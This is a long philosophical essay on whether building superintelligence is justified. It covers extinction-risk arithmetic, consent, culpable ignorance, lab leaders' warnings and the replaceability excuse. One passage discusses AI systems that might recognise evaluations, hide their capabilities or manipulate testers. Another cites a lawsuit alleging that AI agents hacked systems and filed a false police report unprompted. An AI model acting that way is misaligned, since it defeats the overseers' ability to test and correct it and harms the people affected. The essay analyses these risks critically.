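In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) objects that such calculations leave out what happens if nobody builds the technology. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and a superintelligent AI might be able to prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a dangerous operation.

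His daily figure puts the expected deaths in a different light.

| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Time in which as many people die anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 68 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | about 5 days |
| 2 per cent | 160 million | about 2 years and 7 months |
| 10 per cent | 800 million | about 13 years |

If a system with a 2 per cent risk of causing extinction brought the end of ordinary death forward by three years, it would save lives on average. This is a serious argument, but the table makes it look stronger than it is. Many of the people who die on an ordinary day are old, whereas extinction would kill children too. A single release is also unlikely to bring the end of ordinary death forward by that much.

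Bostrom mostly counts years of life instead of deaths. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

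This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In his basic model, each person has a constant yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40, which falls to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch, and the risk of catastrophe shrinks at a constant rate r. It follows from his equations that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

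If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19 per cent. At that level of risk, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but each person would have about a 2 per cent chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have saved them. The wait before launch would be eight months if the risk started at 20 per cent, and about nine years if it started at 50 per cent.

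The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of ordinary deaths. The model assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which would be 200 million deaths. The actual figure is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of humanity. Most people alive today are far from old age, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the actual death rate in the formula, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6 per cent. That is still a huge risk, but it is less than a third of the original threshold.

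Bostrom also tests how other assumptions change the best time to launch. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. People who dislike gambling with their lives should usually wait longer too. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. The old, the sick and the very poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so the many moral theories that give extra weight to the worst off provide a reason to go faster. Healthy young people who call for a long pause should take into account that others would die during it.

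He doesn't recommend rushing all the way. He thinks a pause of months or a few years would improve safety most once researchers have a system capable enough that they can study the real thing instead of guessing about it. He also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might refuse a later one that mattered more. It could drive the work into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so progress would jump when it ended.

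*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about timing. In its main scenario, pausing for a month prevents more danger early on than later, and after about 16 months, pausing for another month does more harm than good. By then the existing model is already dangerous, and little future risk remains for new safety knowledge to reduce. The paper accepts that later months of pause could prevent more danger than early ones if stronger models made safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects. Nobody knows whether they will, so a lab shouldn't rely on either analysis when it postpones caution.

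Speed might also protect humanity as a whole, not only the people alive today. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk from AI against the other dangers that accumulate while we wait. Suppose those dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting then reduces the total risk only until the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. He also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even larger risks, which helps explain why Bostrom's limits are so high.

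### What Bostrom leaves out

*Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom, makes three main complaints. The first is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. The second is that he counts their years and quality of life but largely ignores what they want. Häggström expects most people would think it mad to risk everyone's death for the chance of living to a thousand. The third is that Bostrom says nothing about asking people whether they accept the risk.

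Bostrom had admitted some of this. He says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he leaves future generations for later work and that the paper doesn't by itself support any policy. In a note to the forum version, he also advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. Häggström isn't satisfied, because he thinks a writer is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. That seems harsh, since philosophers often work on one part of a problem at a time. But a lab that cited the 97 per cent figure in its own defence would be misusing the paper.

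Bostrom also notes that the risk figure in his model could equally represent the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. On the simple model, it would be worth killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would call this mass murder, which shows that something besides the average matters.

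The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that the threat of extinction doesn't exempt AI from the standard tools we use for other policies, such as medical decisions. But in medicine, a surgeon may not operate on a patient who has refused, even if the odds are good. If building superintelligence is like surgery, the patients are all eight billion people alive, most of whom have never been asked for their consent.

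### Do people have a right not to be put at risk?

The patient can refuse because she has rights over her own body, and other people's gains don't cancel them. Robert Nozick tried to extend this idea to risk in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If killing someone violates her rights, he asked, how small a chance of killing her also violates them? If any chance does, nobody may drive, and if only chances above some threshold do, we need a reason for where we set it.

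Nozick considered a cut-off that depends on the expected harm to the victim, so that people may impose only very small chances of very bad harms. But even stealing a penny violates a person's rights. If we treat a death as equal to a loss of $10 million, a one in a billion chance of death is as bad as losing a penny, and driving is forbidden again. He also considered letting people impose risks on others as long as they compensate anyone they harm, which may work for a damaged fence but not for extinction.

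A theory of rights limits the reasons a lab may offer for imposing a risk, though it doesn't set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk. The lab must be able to justify to each person any serious risk it imposes on her, and it can't do so just by pointing to large benefits for somebody else, as it could on the expected-value test.

T. M. Scanlon made this kind of justification the basis of his moral theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We compare people's objections one at a time, so a million small benefits can't together outweigh one person's death. This seems to rule out most of modern life. Building motorways, for example, is almost certain to kill someone, and that person's objection would be stronger than any driver's wish to save time.

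In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick avoids this result by considering each person's prospects before the event. He imagines a million children who will all die of a virus unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed but otherwise fails, so about a thousand children will die. If we compared the children's objections afterwards, the dead would have the strongest ones and we would have to choose the vaccine that paralyses. But beforehand, every child has better prospects with the other vaccine, so a parent who cared only about her own child could choose it, and Frick thinks we may too.

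A lab could use the same reasoning. If its system gave everyone better medicine at a one in a million risk of death, roughly the risk a person accepts in driving a few hundred miles, most people would have little to complain about. If the risk of death were 2 per cent, a healthy 20-year-old would have a much stronger objection. A dying woman could also object to delaying the system, and on Scanlon's view her objection counts as much as anyone's.

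But the lab's release would do less for her than the vaccine does for the children, who will certainly die without it. She would probably die whether or not the lab waited three months. If specialised AI could produce the treatments she needs, as Bostrom thinks possible, she may not need a more dangerous general system. The lab would also be exposing the 20-year-old to a new danger, whereas it did not cause the woman's illness. Her objection still counts, but these points make it weaker than the surgery comparison suggests.

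Frick's approach also has a weakness, because a small enough risk to each person leaves nobody with a strong complaint, even if the expected death toll is 8,000. Extinction would also destroy things that are hard to express as any one person's complaint, such as every family line and any chance of putting right what went wrong. So a lab that has satisfied Frick's test still has to consider the total harm.

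In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that a risk can wrong people even if nothing happens to them, because it takes away safe options. If someone hides traps along the path you use, you can no longer walk there safely, even if you never step on one. People can avoid most risks. Someone who fears flying can take the train, but nobody can move to a place where a superintelligent AI couldn't reach them. By Oberdiek's reasoning, a risk of extinction is unusually hard to justify, because everyone who would prefer to live without it loses that option.

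The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a condition that explains why driving is different. He thinks we may expose a person to a risk if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, and they all get the use of the roads. A farmer in Malawi doesn't expose a lab's shareholders to any comparable risk, and he may get little from its products. To meet Hansson's condition, a lab would have to show that people like him can expect a real share of the benefits.

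### Who could say yes for everyone?

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient understands the risks and may refuse. Häggström concludes that asking for such consent can't work for a technology that affects everyone. If every person has a veto, a single refusal stops the project, and even if only one person in a million objected, there would be 8,000 refusals. Hardly any large project in history could have gone ahead under such a rule. But Hansson, whom Häggström cites, denies that anything less than a veto for each person is informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

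Giving everyone a veto over new technology wouldn't be neutral. One person could block a technology for everyone who wanted it, including people who might die without it. The people who wanted it could fairly object that the delay didn't require their consent.

Häggström therefore replaces individual consent with collective consent. In his 2025 paper, he asks for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He adds that a successful project would transform every part of society, so people would have a claim to be consulted even if the chance of extinction were zero.

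The available evidence suggests that most Americans would not currently agree to the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It also cites an October 2025 public statement in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement about safety and "strong public buy-in". Poll answers don't amount to permission or prohibition, since people give them in a few seconds and bear no responsibility for the result. Still, a lab can hardly claim that the public silently agrees with it when most people polled say otherwise.

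A majority vote would not justify every gamble. Five people in a lifeboat have no right to vote to play Russian roulette with the sixth. Approval would carry more weight if everyone who voted for the risk also bore it, if the vote set a limit on the risk, and if people could withdraw their approval when the evidence changed. Elected governments already do something like this for nuclear power and new medicines. They set up regulators that can refuse a licence, and voters can replace the government. This system is a more realistic model than a worldwide referendum.

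The main gap in this model is that one country's voters can't consent for the rest of the world, so authorising a risk of extinction would require some agreement between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt development, possibly for decades, and holds that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to act, based on the right to life and the precautionary principle. Under that principle, uncertainty about a serious and irreversible harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Their conclusion concerns states, and other lawyers may not accept that the principle binds states in this way.

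A lab can't create these institutions by itself, but it can publish what it knows about the risk, support a regulator with the power to stop it, and obey if told to stop. A lab that lobbies against giving any regulator that power can't excuse itself by saying there was nobody to ask.

### Would the first bomb ignite the air?

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced a question like this during the Second World War, when they wondered whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In a report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusing nitrogen could supply it, even on generous assumptions about how easily nitrogen fuses, so the reaction would die out.

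They had worked from theory without satisfactory experiments, and they couldn't rule out some more complicated way for the air to burn. As Häggström notes, they ended by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental foundations make "further work on the subject highly desirable". He presents the Trinity test of July 1945 as going ahead despite this doubt. The report is dated 1946, though, so the project's leaders can't have read that sentence before the test. They were relying on earlier wartime calculations that had reached the same conclusion.

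According to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. A risk of that size would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the some 2.3 billion people then alive. Aaronson's limit for AI is more than 6,000 times as high. Compton also had the excuse of a war, although Germany had surrendered two months before the bomb was tested.

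Häggström sees a similarity between the report and the technical paper that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. The paper concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI released the model anyway. Neither GPT-4 nor the bomb destroyed the world, but we now know that the bomb could not have ignited the air, and the physicists had a theory that roughly explained why. Labs have no comparably strong theory for predicting what a new AI system will do. The physicists' answer also held for later bombs of the same kind, whereas labs face the question again with every more capable AI system.

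Labs try to fill this gap by testing, but Häggström thinks this doesn't work, for three reasons. No finite set of tests can cover all the situations in which a system will be used. A clever enough system may recognise a test and hide what it can do, so testers would have to trust the system before they could trust the results. And a system that is dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers. These are good reasons to doubt a result that shows no danger, but he goes too far when he calls the procedure, strictly speaking, useless. Tests can still reveal danger, as the four bad runs did at the imagined lab.

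He concludes that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful AI systems without meaningful guarantees that they won't one day kill us all. If the risk is as high as he believes, his conclusion is very hard to resist. At 10 per cent or more, a lab would be taking away everyone's safe options, almost any healthy young person could reasonably object, and no public has authorised the risk. Only a calculation like Bostrom's could favour going ahead, and at the actual death rate even his basic model would usually favour waiting. At one in a million, the case against building is much weaker, and demanding a guarantee would be unreasonable, since vaccine makers can't give one either. But a lab that can't tell whether its risk is one in a million or one in ten has no right to take that risk on everyone's behalf until it has grounds for thinking the risk is tiny, as the Manhattan Project's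 physicists did.

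## Do leaders who warn of the danger bear more blame for going on?

Several people who run frontier labs have estimated the risk, and their figures are much closer to one in ten than to one in a million. Others in the industry call the danger remote or imaginary. Most of the pre-2026 statements in this table appear in the Future of Life Institute's record of what lab leaders say about extreme risks.

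| Date | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" |
| 2023 | Altman | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" |
| May 2023 | Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" |
| 2023 | Amodei | A 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation |
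| 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | A "10-20% chance AI goes bad" |
| 2024 | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | Worries about extinction are "complete B.S." |
| 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Deception by AI is among the "longer-term theoretical risks" |
| 2025 | Altman | Living through the change "will feel impressive but manageable" |
| 2025 | Amodei | A 25 per cent chance of disastrous outcomes |
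| September 2026 | Amodei | Building AI "too fast is reckless" |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | The risks can't be zero, but "we can make them very small" |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | AI vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control" |

Amodei's 25 per cent figure comes from CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. His later statements are from the essays *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The last line is from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

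Some of these remarks deserve less weight than others. Altman's 2015 remark was partly a joke, since he added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Amodei's percentages cover the whole industry and refer to a catastrophe for civilisation, which need not kill everyone. But the 2023 statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety was short and serious, and it ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

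### The test for recklessness

People are reckless if they knowingly take a substantial risk without adequate justification.

These leaders' awareness of the danger is easy to show, because someone who signs a statement about extinction and later estimates the risk can't say that it never occurred to him. His company knows about it too. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued five labs in San Francisco to stop them from developing more capable systems. According to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, the complaint cites a filing that Anthropic made with the US securities regulator two days earlier. In it, Anthropic said that an AI catastrophe might do more harm than the insurance industry could cover. Companies often list remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves, so we can't infer from this one how likely Anthropic thinks the harm is. We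 also can't infer from general warnings what a leader knew about a particular model, which would require the lab's own test results.

The risk is also substantial, even if we discount Amodei's figures heavily. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, only one in ten such catastrophes would kill everyone, and one lab's decision to continue accounts for a hundredth of the danger. That decision would still carry a one in 10,000 chance of extinction (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01), or about 800,000 expected deaths.

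Amodei might object that Anthropic lowers the overall risk, because the industry would be more dangerous without it. This is a claim that Anthropic is justified in taking the risk. A surgeon who operates on a failing heart knows that the operation may kill the patient, but we don't call her reckless, because she has a good enough reason to take that risk.

So the dispute is about whether the labs have a good enough reason to go on. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and he rejects the idea that building it is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that. He also thinks Anthropic's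 example improves its rivals, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

He is right about the dice, but this makes his estimates more troubling. If the right choices would make the risk very small, a 25 per cent chance of disaster is partly a forecast that people in the industry will choose badly. A leader who makes that forecast needs to explain why his own company's choices will be better, and why they will be enough.

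In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risk acceptable. The recruiting story has the same weakness, because it suggests that rivals copy Anthropic's practices but not that those practices would keep a much more capable system under control. Amodei also admits that a company at the front of the field speeds everyone up. Going on is justified only if the improvement in safety outweighs that acceleration, and he estimates neither.

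Amodei's sincerity can't fill this gap, because the *Model Penal Code* measures recklessness by what a law-abiding person would do in the actor's situation, not by whether the actor thinks his reasons are good. A man who drives past a school at 90 miles an hour to catch the start of a football match is reckless even if he honestly believes the match is worth the risk. Amodei's reasons are far better than the driver's, but they have to meet the same standard.

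That leaves conscious disregard, which lab leaders might deny by pointing to how much time and money they spend on addressing the danger. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, although smaller-scale research continues. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

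But people can think constantly about a risk and still disregard it, in the sense that matters here, by going ahead when the remaining risk is too high. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Six weeks is 6 to 12 per cent of that time. He had hoped to gain the rest through coordination with other companies and governments. Anthropic can't bring that about alone, but it can decide what to release in the meantime. A Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models after the September warnings, and that Anthropic released two in November. If the remaining risk is unjustified, the leaders are still reckless, though less so because of these precautions.

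### Does honest disbelief excuse?

LeCun seems less blameworthy than leaders who warn of the danger. If he sincerely thinks the danger is nonsense, he isn't aware of a substantial risk, so he can't be consciously disregarding one and would be negligent at most.

The mathematician W. K. Clifford explained what is wrong with this excuse in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about whether it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he talks himself out of them by recalling how many storms the ship has survived. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought him guilty of the passengers' deaths, however sincere he was, because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had. A lab that infers that its next model is safe because the previous ones did no great harm is reasoning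 much as the shipowner did.

Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, and it doesn't require self-deception. In a 1983 article with that title, Holly Smith describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He didn't know the danger, but a recent issue of his medical journal had described it, and he hadn't read it. He is certainly to blame for not keeping up with the research. Philosophers disagree about whether he is also to blame for the injury, but few would accept his good intentions as an excuse.

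How thoroughly someone must investigate a risk depends on how many people it could hurt, how easily he could learn about it, and whether informed people have warned him. By all three measures, the head of a frontier lab must investigate very thoroughly. He is putting billions of people at risk, he has the models and the staff and money to study them, and the heads of rival labs have said publicly that they are afraid. At a minimum, he should have people who expect to find dangerous behaviour look for it in his systems, and he should say in advance what result would change his mind. Because he profits if the findings are reassuring, someone without shares in the company should judge them.

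LeCun said in 2024 that it was too early to worry about superintelligence, because nobody had even "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine that could outsmart a cat. An honest scientist could accept this argument, but the evidence has changed. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, all without human direction. None of this shows that AI could wipe out humanity, and LeCun may still be right that current designs won't lead to superintelligence. But anyone who relies on the comparison with a cat now has to explain how such simple systems did what the complaint alleges.

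Even a confidently sceptical leader should allow for being wrong. Suppose the worried leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and he is 95 per cent sure they are mistaken. He should then put the chance at one in 200 or more (0.05 × 0.10). That is not a negligible chance of killing billions of people, so disbelief excuses him completely only if he has very good grounds for being nearly certain.

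Zuckerberg probably can't excuse himself by saying he didn't believe in the danger. In a 2024 interview, he called deception a longer-term risk and said it made sense to worry about bioweapons, but that Meta focused more on "the types of risks that we see today". This is a judgement about when the risks will become serious, and he has a duty to keep checking it as models improve.

Altman, by contrast, once sounded much more worried than he does now. In 2023 he urged senators to require licences for advanced AI. By 2025 he was telling them that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership, and had begun writing that society is "resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". He was entitled to change his mind, but society's resilience is a poor reason to worry less about extinction, because no one would be left to adapt.

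Leaders can't escape blame just by denying the danger, though a leader who investigated it carefully and reached a mistaken but reasonable view is much less to blame.

### Confession or candour?

The plaintiffs in San Francisco treat the warnings almost as a confession. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads one of the groups, said that the companies keep racing to build systems "that they admit they cannot reliably control". The Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* reprinted a press release in which Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the companies' practices reckless. The warnings support the claim that the companies know about the danger, but they don't show that the companies lack a justification, because Amodei has never conceded that.

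If leaders who warn of catastrophe are to blame for going on, it is because of what they know and do, and the warning only makes that easier to prove. Suppose two executives both privately put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and both keep building. One says so in public, and the other tells everyone that the technology is safe. The second is clearly worse, because she also deceives the people she endangers. Leaders who warn and go on without adequate justification are therefore more to blame than a sceptic who made an honest and careful mistake, but less than a colleague who shares their fears and hides them. If critics punished only those who speak up, other leaders would learn to keep quiet.

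Amodei thinks this openness deserves credit. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports his view that public concern about AI is justified, and that transparency about real risks is how democratic accountability should work. That seems right but incomplete. Warning people of a danger is better than exposing them to it silently, though they would still prefer not to be exposed.

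The companies also choose what to tell people and when, and a late warning gives people little chance to object. In his September essay, Amodei conceded that in Anthropic's long risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Julie Guirado, writing in Persuasion (2026), makes a similar complaint about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for public release and shared it with selected companies so they could fix the flaws. Guirado objects that Anthropic told policymakers and the public only after it had built the model and chosen its partners.

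### The charge of strategy

Some critics think the warnings mainly serve the companies. Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) contrasts the labs with tobacco firms, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the technology's makers can control it. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and that none of them observed it.

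Müller and Spielkamp, his colleagues at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, explain in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* why such talk would be convenient. They argue that superintelligence poses no financial risk to a company, because either people keep control of it and profits are safe, or everyone dies and profits don't matter. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but object that huge hypothetical death tolls draw attention away from immediate harms, which are harder to quantify.

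*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported similar suspicions. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the talk of extinction was distracting from military systems that already kill people. Investment analyst Harrison Rolfes thought the big labs were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors before going public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over fears much like Coxon's, worried that the companies' statements would use up the political will to restrain them. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

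Kayser-Bril's account doesn't fully explain the warnings. Musk and Altman were warning about AI in 2014 and 2015, long before there was an EU AI Act for the industry to derail, and people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. The warnings are also an odd form of marketing, because they give plaintiffs their best evidence against the companies. But a warning can be sincere and still distract people or help a company, so Shoker's complaint may be correct even if every executive means what he says.

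Critics have to choose between accusing the leaders of hype and accusing them of recklessness. If the leaders don't believe their own warnings, they are misleading the public, but the warnings are no evidence that they knowingly risked everyone's lives. If they do believe them, the charge of recklessness is serious and the charge of hype mostly fails.

Some public evidence bears on whether these warnings are sincere. A sincere leader should give the same warning whether or not it helps his company. Ojha notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei said the same things when OpenAI was clearly ahead as he did once Anthropic was leading. Amodei's November essay appeared after Anthropic had already raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, so he can't have written it to attract buyers for that sale. But Anthropic's shares rose the day the essay appeared, and a listed company has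 other reasons to look responsible. Altman's turn against licensing is harder to reconcile with a steady belief in the danger.

A sincere leader should also ask for rules that match the danger and bind his own company. Dario Amodei's earlier plan put transparency laws first and binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* called this "a negligently risky bet" if powerful AI was a year or two away. Amodei has since moved closer to what his warnings imply, and now wants the government to be able to halt development. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is weaker. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it relies on standards that the labs would agree among themselves, and doesn't say where the first limit would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

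On this evidence, Amodei probably believes what he says and also benefits from saying it, while Altman's case is less clear. We would learn more from the labs' private records. If executives gave their boards much lower risk estimates than they gave the public, the warnings were partly hype. If their private estimates were higher, they were less candid in public than they seemed, and the case that they acted recklessly would be stronger.

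## Is a lab excused if rivals would build the same thing anyway?

Lab leaders who fear a catastrophe but keep building often say that somebody else would build the same systems if they stopped. Guirado, writing in Persuasion, thinks all the leading AI companies share this motive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Musk has given this reason for taking part in the race. In a 2015 email to Musk, later disclosed in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Philosophers discuss this as the replaceability argument, the claim that an act is excused or permitted because someone else would have done it anyway.

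A lab that says rivals would build the same thing anyway may mean that its work makes no difference, that its participation makes things better, or that it can't stop the race alone. People often treat these claims as one, but they need different evidence, and the first two can't both be true.

### Does one lab make no difference?

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any one person for that person to notice. If such small harms didn't count, the bandits could take all the villagers' lunches without doing anything wrong. Glover thinks we should add up the small harms, so each bandit is still responsible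 for one lunch (100 × 1/100). By the same reasoning, a lab can't excuse itself by saying that it speeds up the whole field only a little.

Labs that offer this excuse usually mean that a rival would take their place if they stopped. But a rival's system normally adds to the danger from a lab's own system rather than replacing it. Suppose two labs each run an independent 5 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 per cent. If one lab stops, the risk falls to 5 per cent, unless the other lab then builds more, or builds less carefully. Stopping would make no difference at all only if rivals took over the lab's staff, chips and customers and did equally dangerous things with them, just as soon.

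If one lab stopped, rivals would partly fill the gap, but it would take them time. *An International Agreement* estimates that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. One lab stopping alone would cause a shorter delay, because its American rivals are closer behind. Still, anyone who agrees with Amodei about the value of an extra year or two can't dismiss a few months. A leading lab that closed because it thought its product might kill everyone would also frighten people, including its rivals' employees. Coxon's resignation got lawmakers' attention even though he was only one researcher.

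Even if rivals would build exactly the same thing, that alone wouldn't excuse a lab. The owner of a stolen bicycle can still blame the thief, even if the thief knew that someone else was about to steal it.

### George's job

Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) includes a better argument for taking part. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously than George would.

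This gives George a positive reason to take the job, since the weapons would arrive later if he did. Amodei makes the same kind of claim about Anthropic in his November essay, where he writes that its founders believed they could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

Williams thought George could rightly refuse. On his view, each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, not for what we fail to stop others from doing. George's opposition to these weapons is also part of who he is, so he can't just weigh it against his salary and the other man's zeal. This appeal to integrity is weaker for a company, which has no comparable inner life, and the people at risk have more reason to care about the size of the danger than about anyone's integrity. But Williams's point about responsibility still applies. If George takes the job and a compound he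 made kills a town, he has to answer to the survivors for it, even if the other man would have made a worse one.

The colleague's argument also requires George to be less zealous than the other man would be. If he works just as hard in order to keep the job, the argument no longer justifies his taking it.

### Ten per cent or twelve?

Suppose the risk of human extinction is 10 per cent if a careful lab joins the field. Whether it should join depends on what would happen if it stayed out.

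| If the lab stays out | Risk if it joins | Risk if it stays out | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rivals take the lead | 10% | 12% | 160 million fewer expected deaths |
| The race slows down | 10% | 9% | 80 million more expected deaths |

In the first case, the lab builds something that might kill people, but everyone is still safer than if it had not joined, so it is hard to see who could reasonably object to its joining. In the second case, the same lab, with the same staff and safety tests, increases the risk to everyone because its products and fundraising push its rivals to hurry.

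If the lab doesn't know which case it is in, it can weight the two cases by their probability. If p is the probability that careless rivals would take the lead, the expected risk of staying out is 12p + 9(1 − p) per cent, which exceeds the 10 per cent risk of joining when p is above one third. On these figures, a founder who puts p at 40 per cent should join, and one who puts it at 30 per cent should not. Nobody can measure p to within ten percentage points, and the founder who estimates it has a financial reason to choose the higher figure, since joining could make them rich. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion soon after its shares began trading in November 2026.

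This can go wrong even when founders are honest. Five groups might each consider starting a careful lab when any such lab would in fact raise the risk. If each group has an independent one in four chance of mistakenly concluding that its lab would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 per cent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It suggests that the people who founded the existing labs were partly selected for optimism about their own influence.

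Some evidence could check their estimates. If the lab makes its rivals more careful, they should adopt its practices soon after it does, and their systems should then behave better in tests that outsiders run. In a recent example of the first, Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. This is the sort of influence Amodei claims to have, though a promise isn't yet a change in how OpenAI trains its models.

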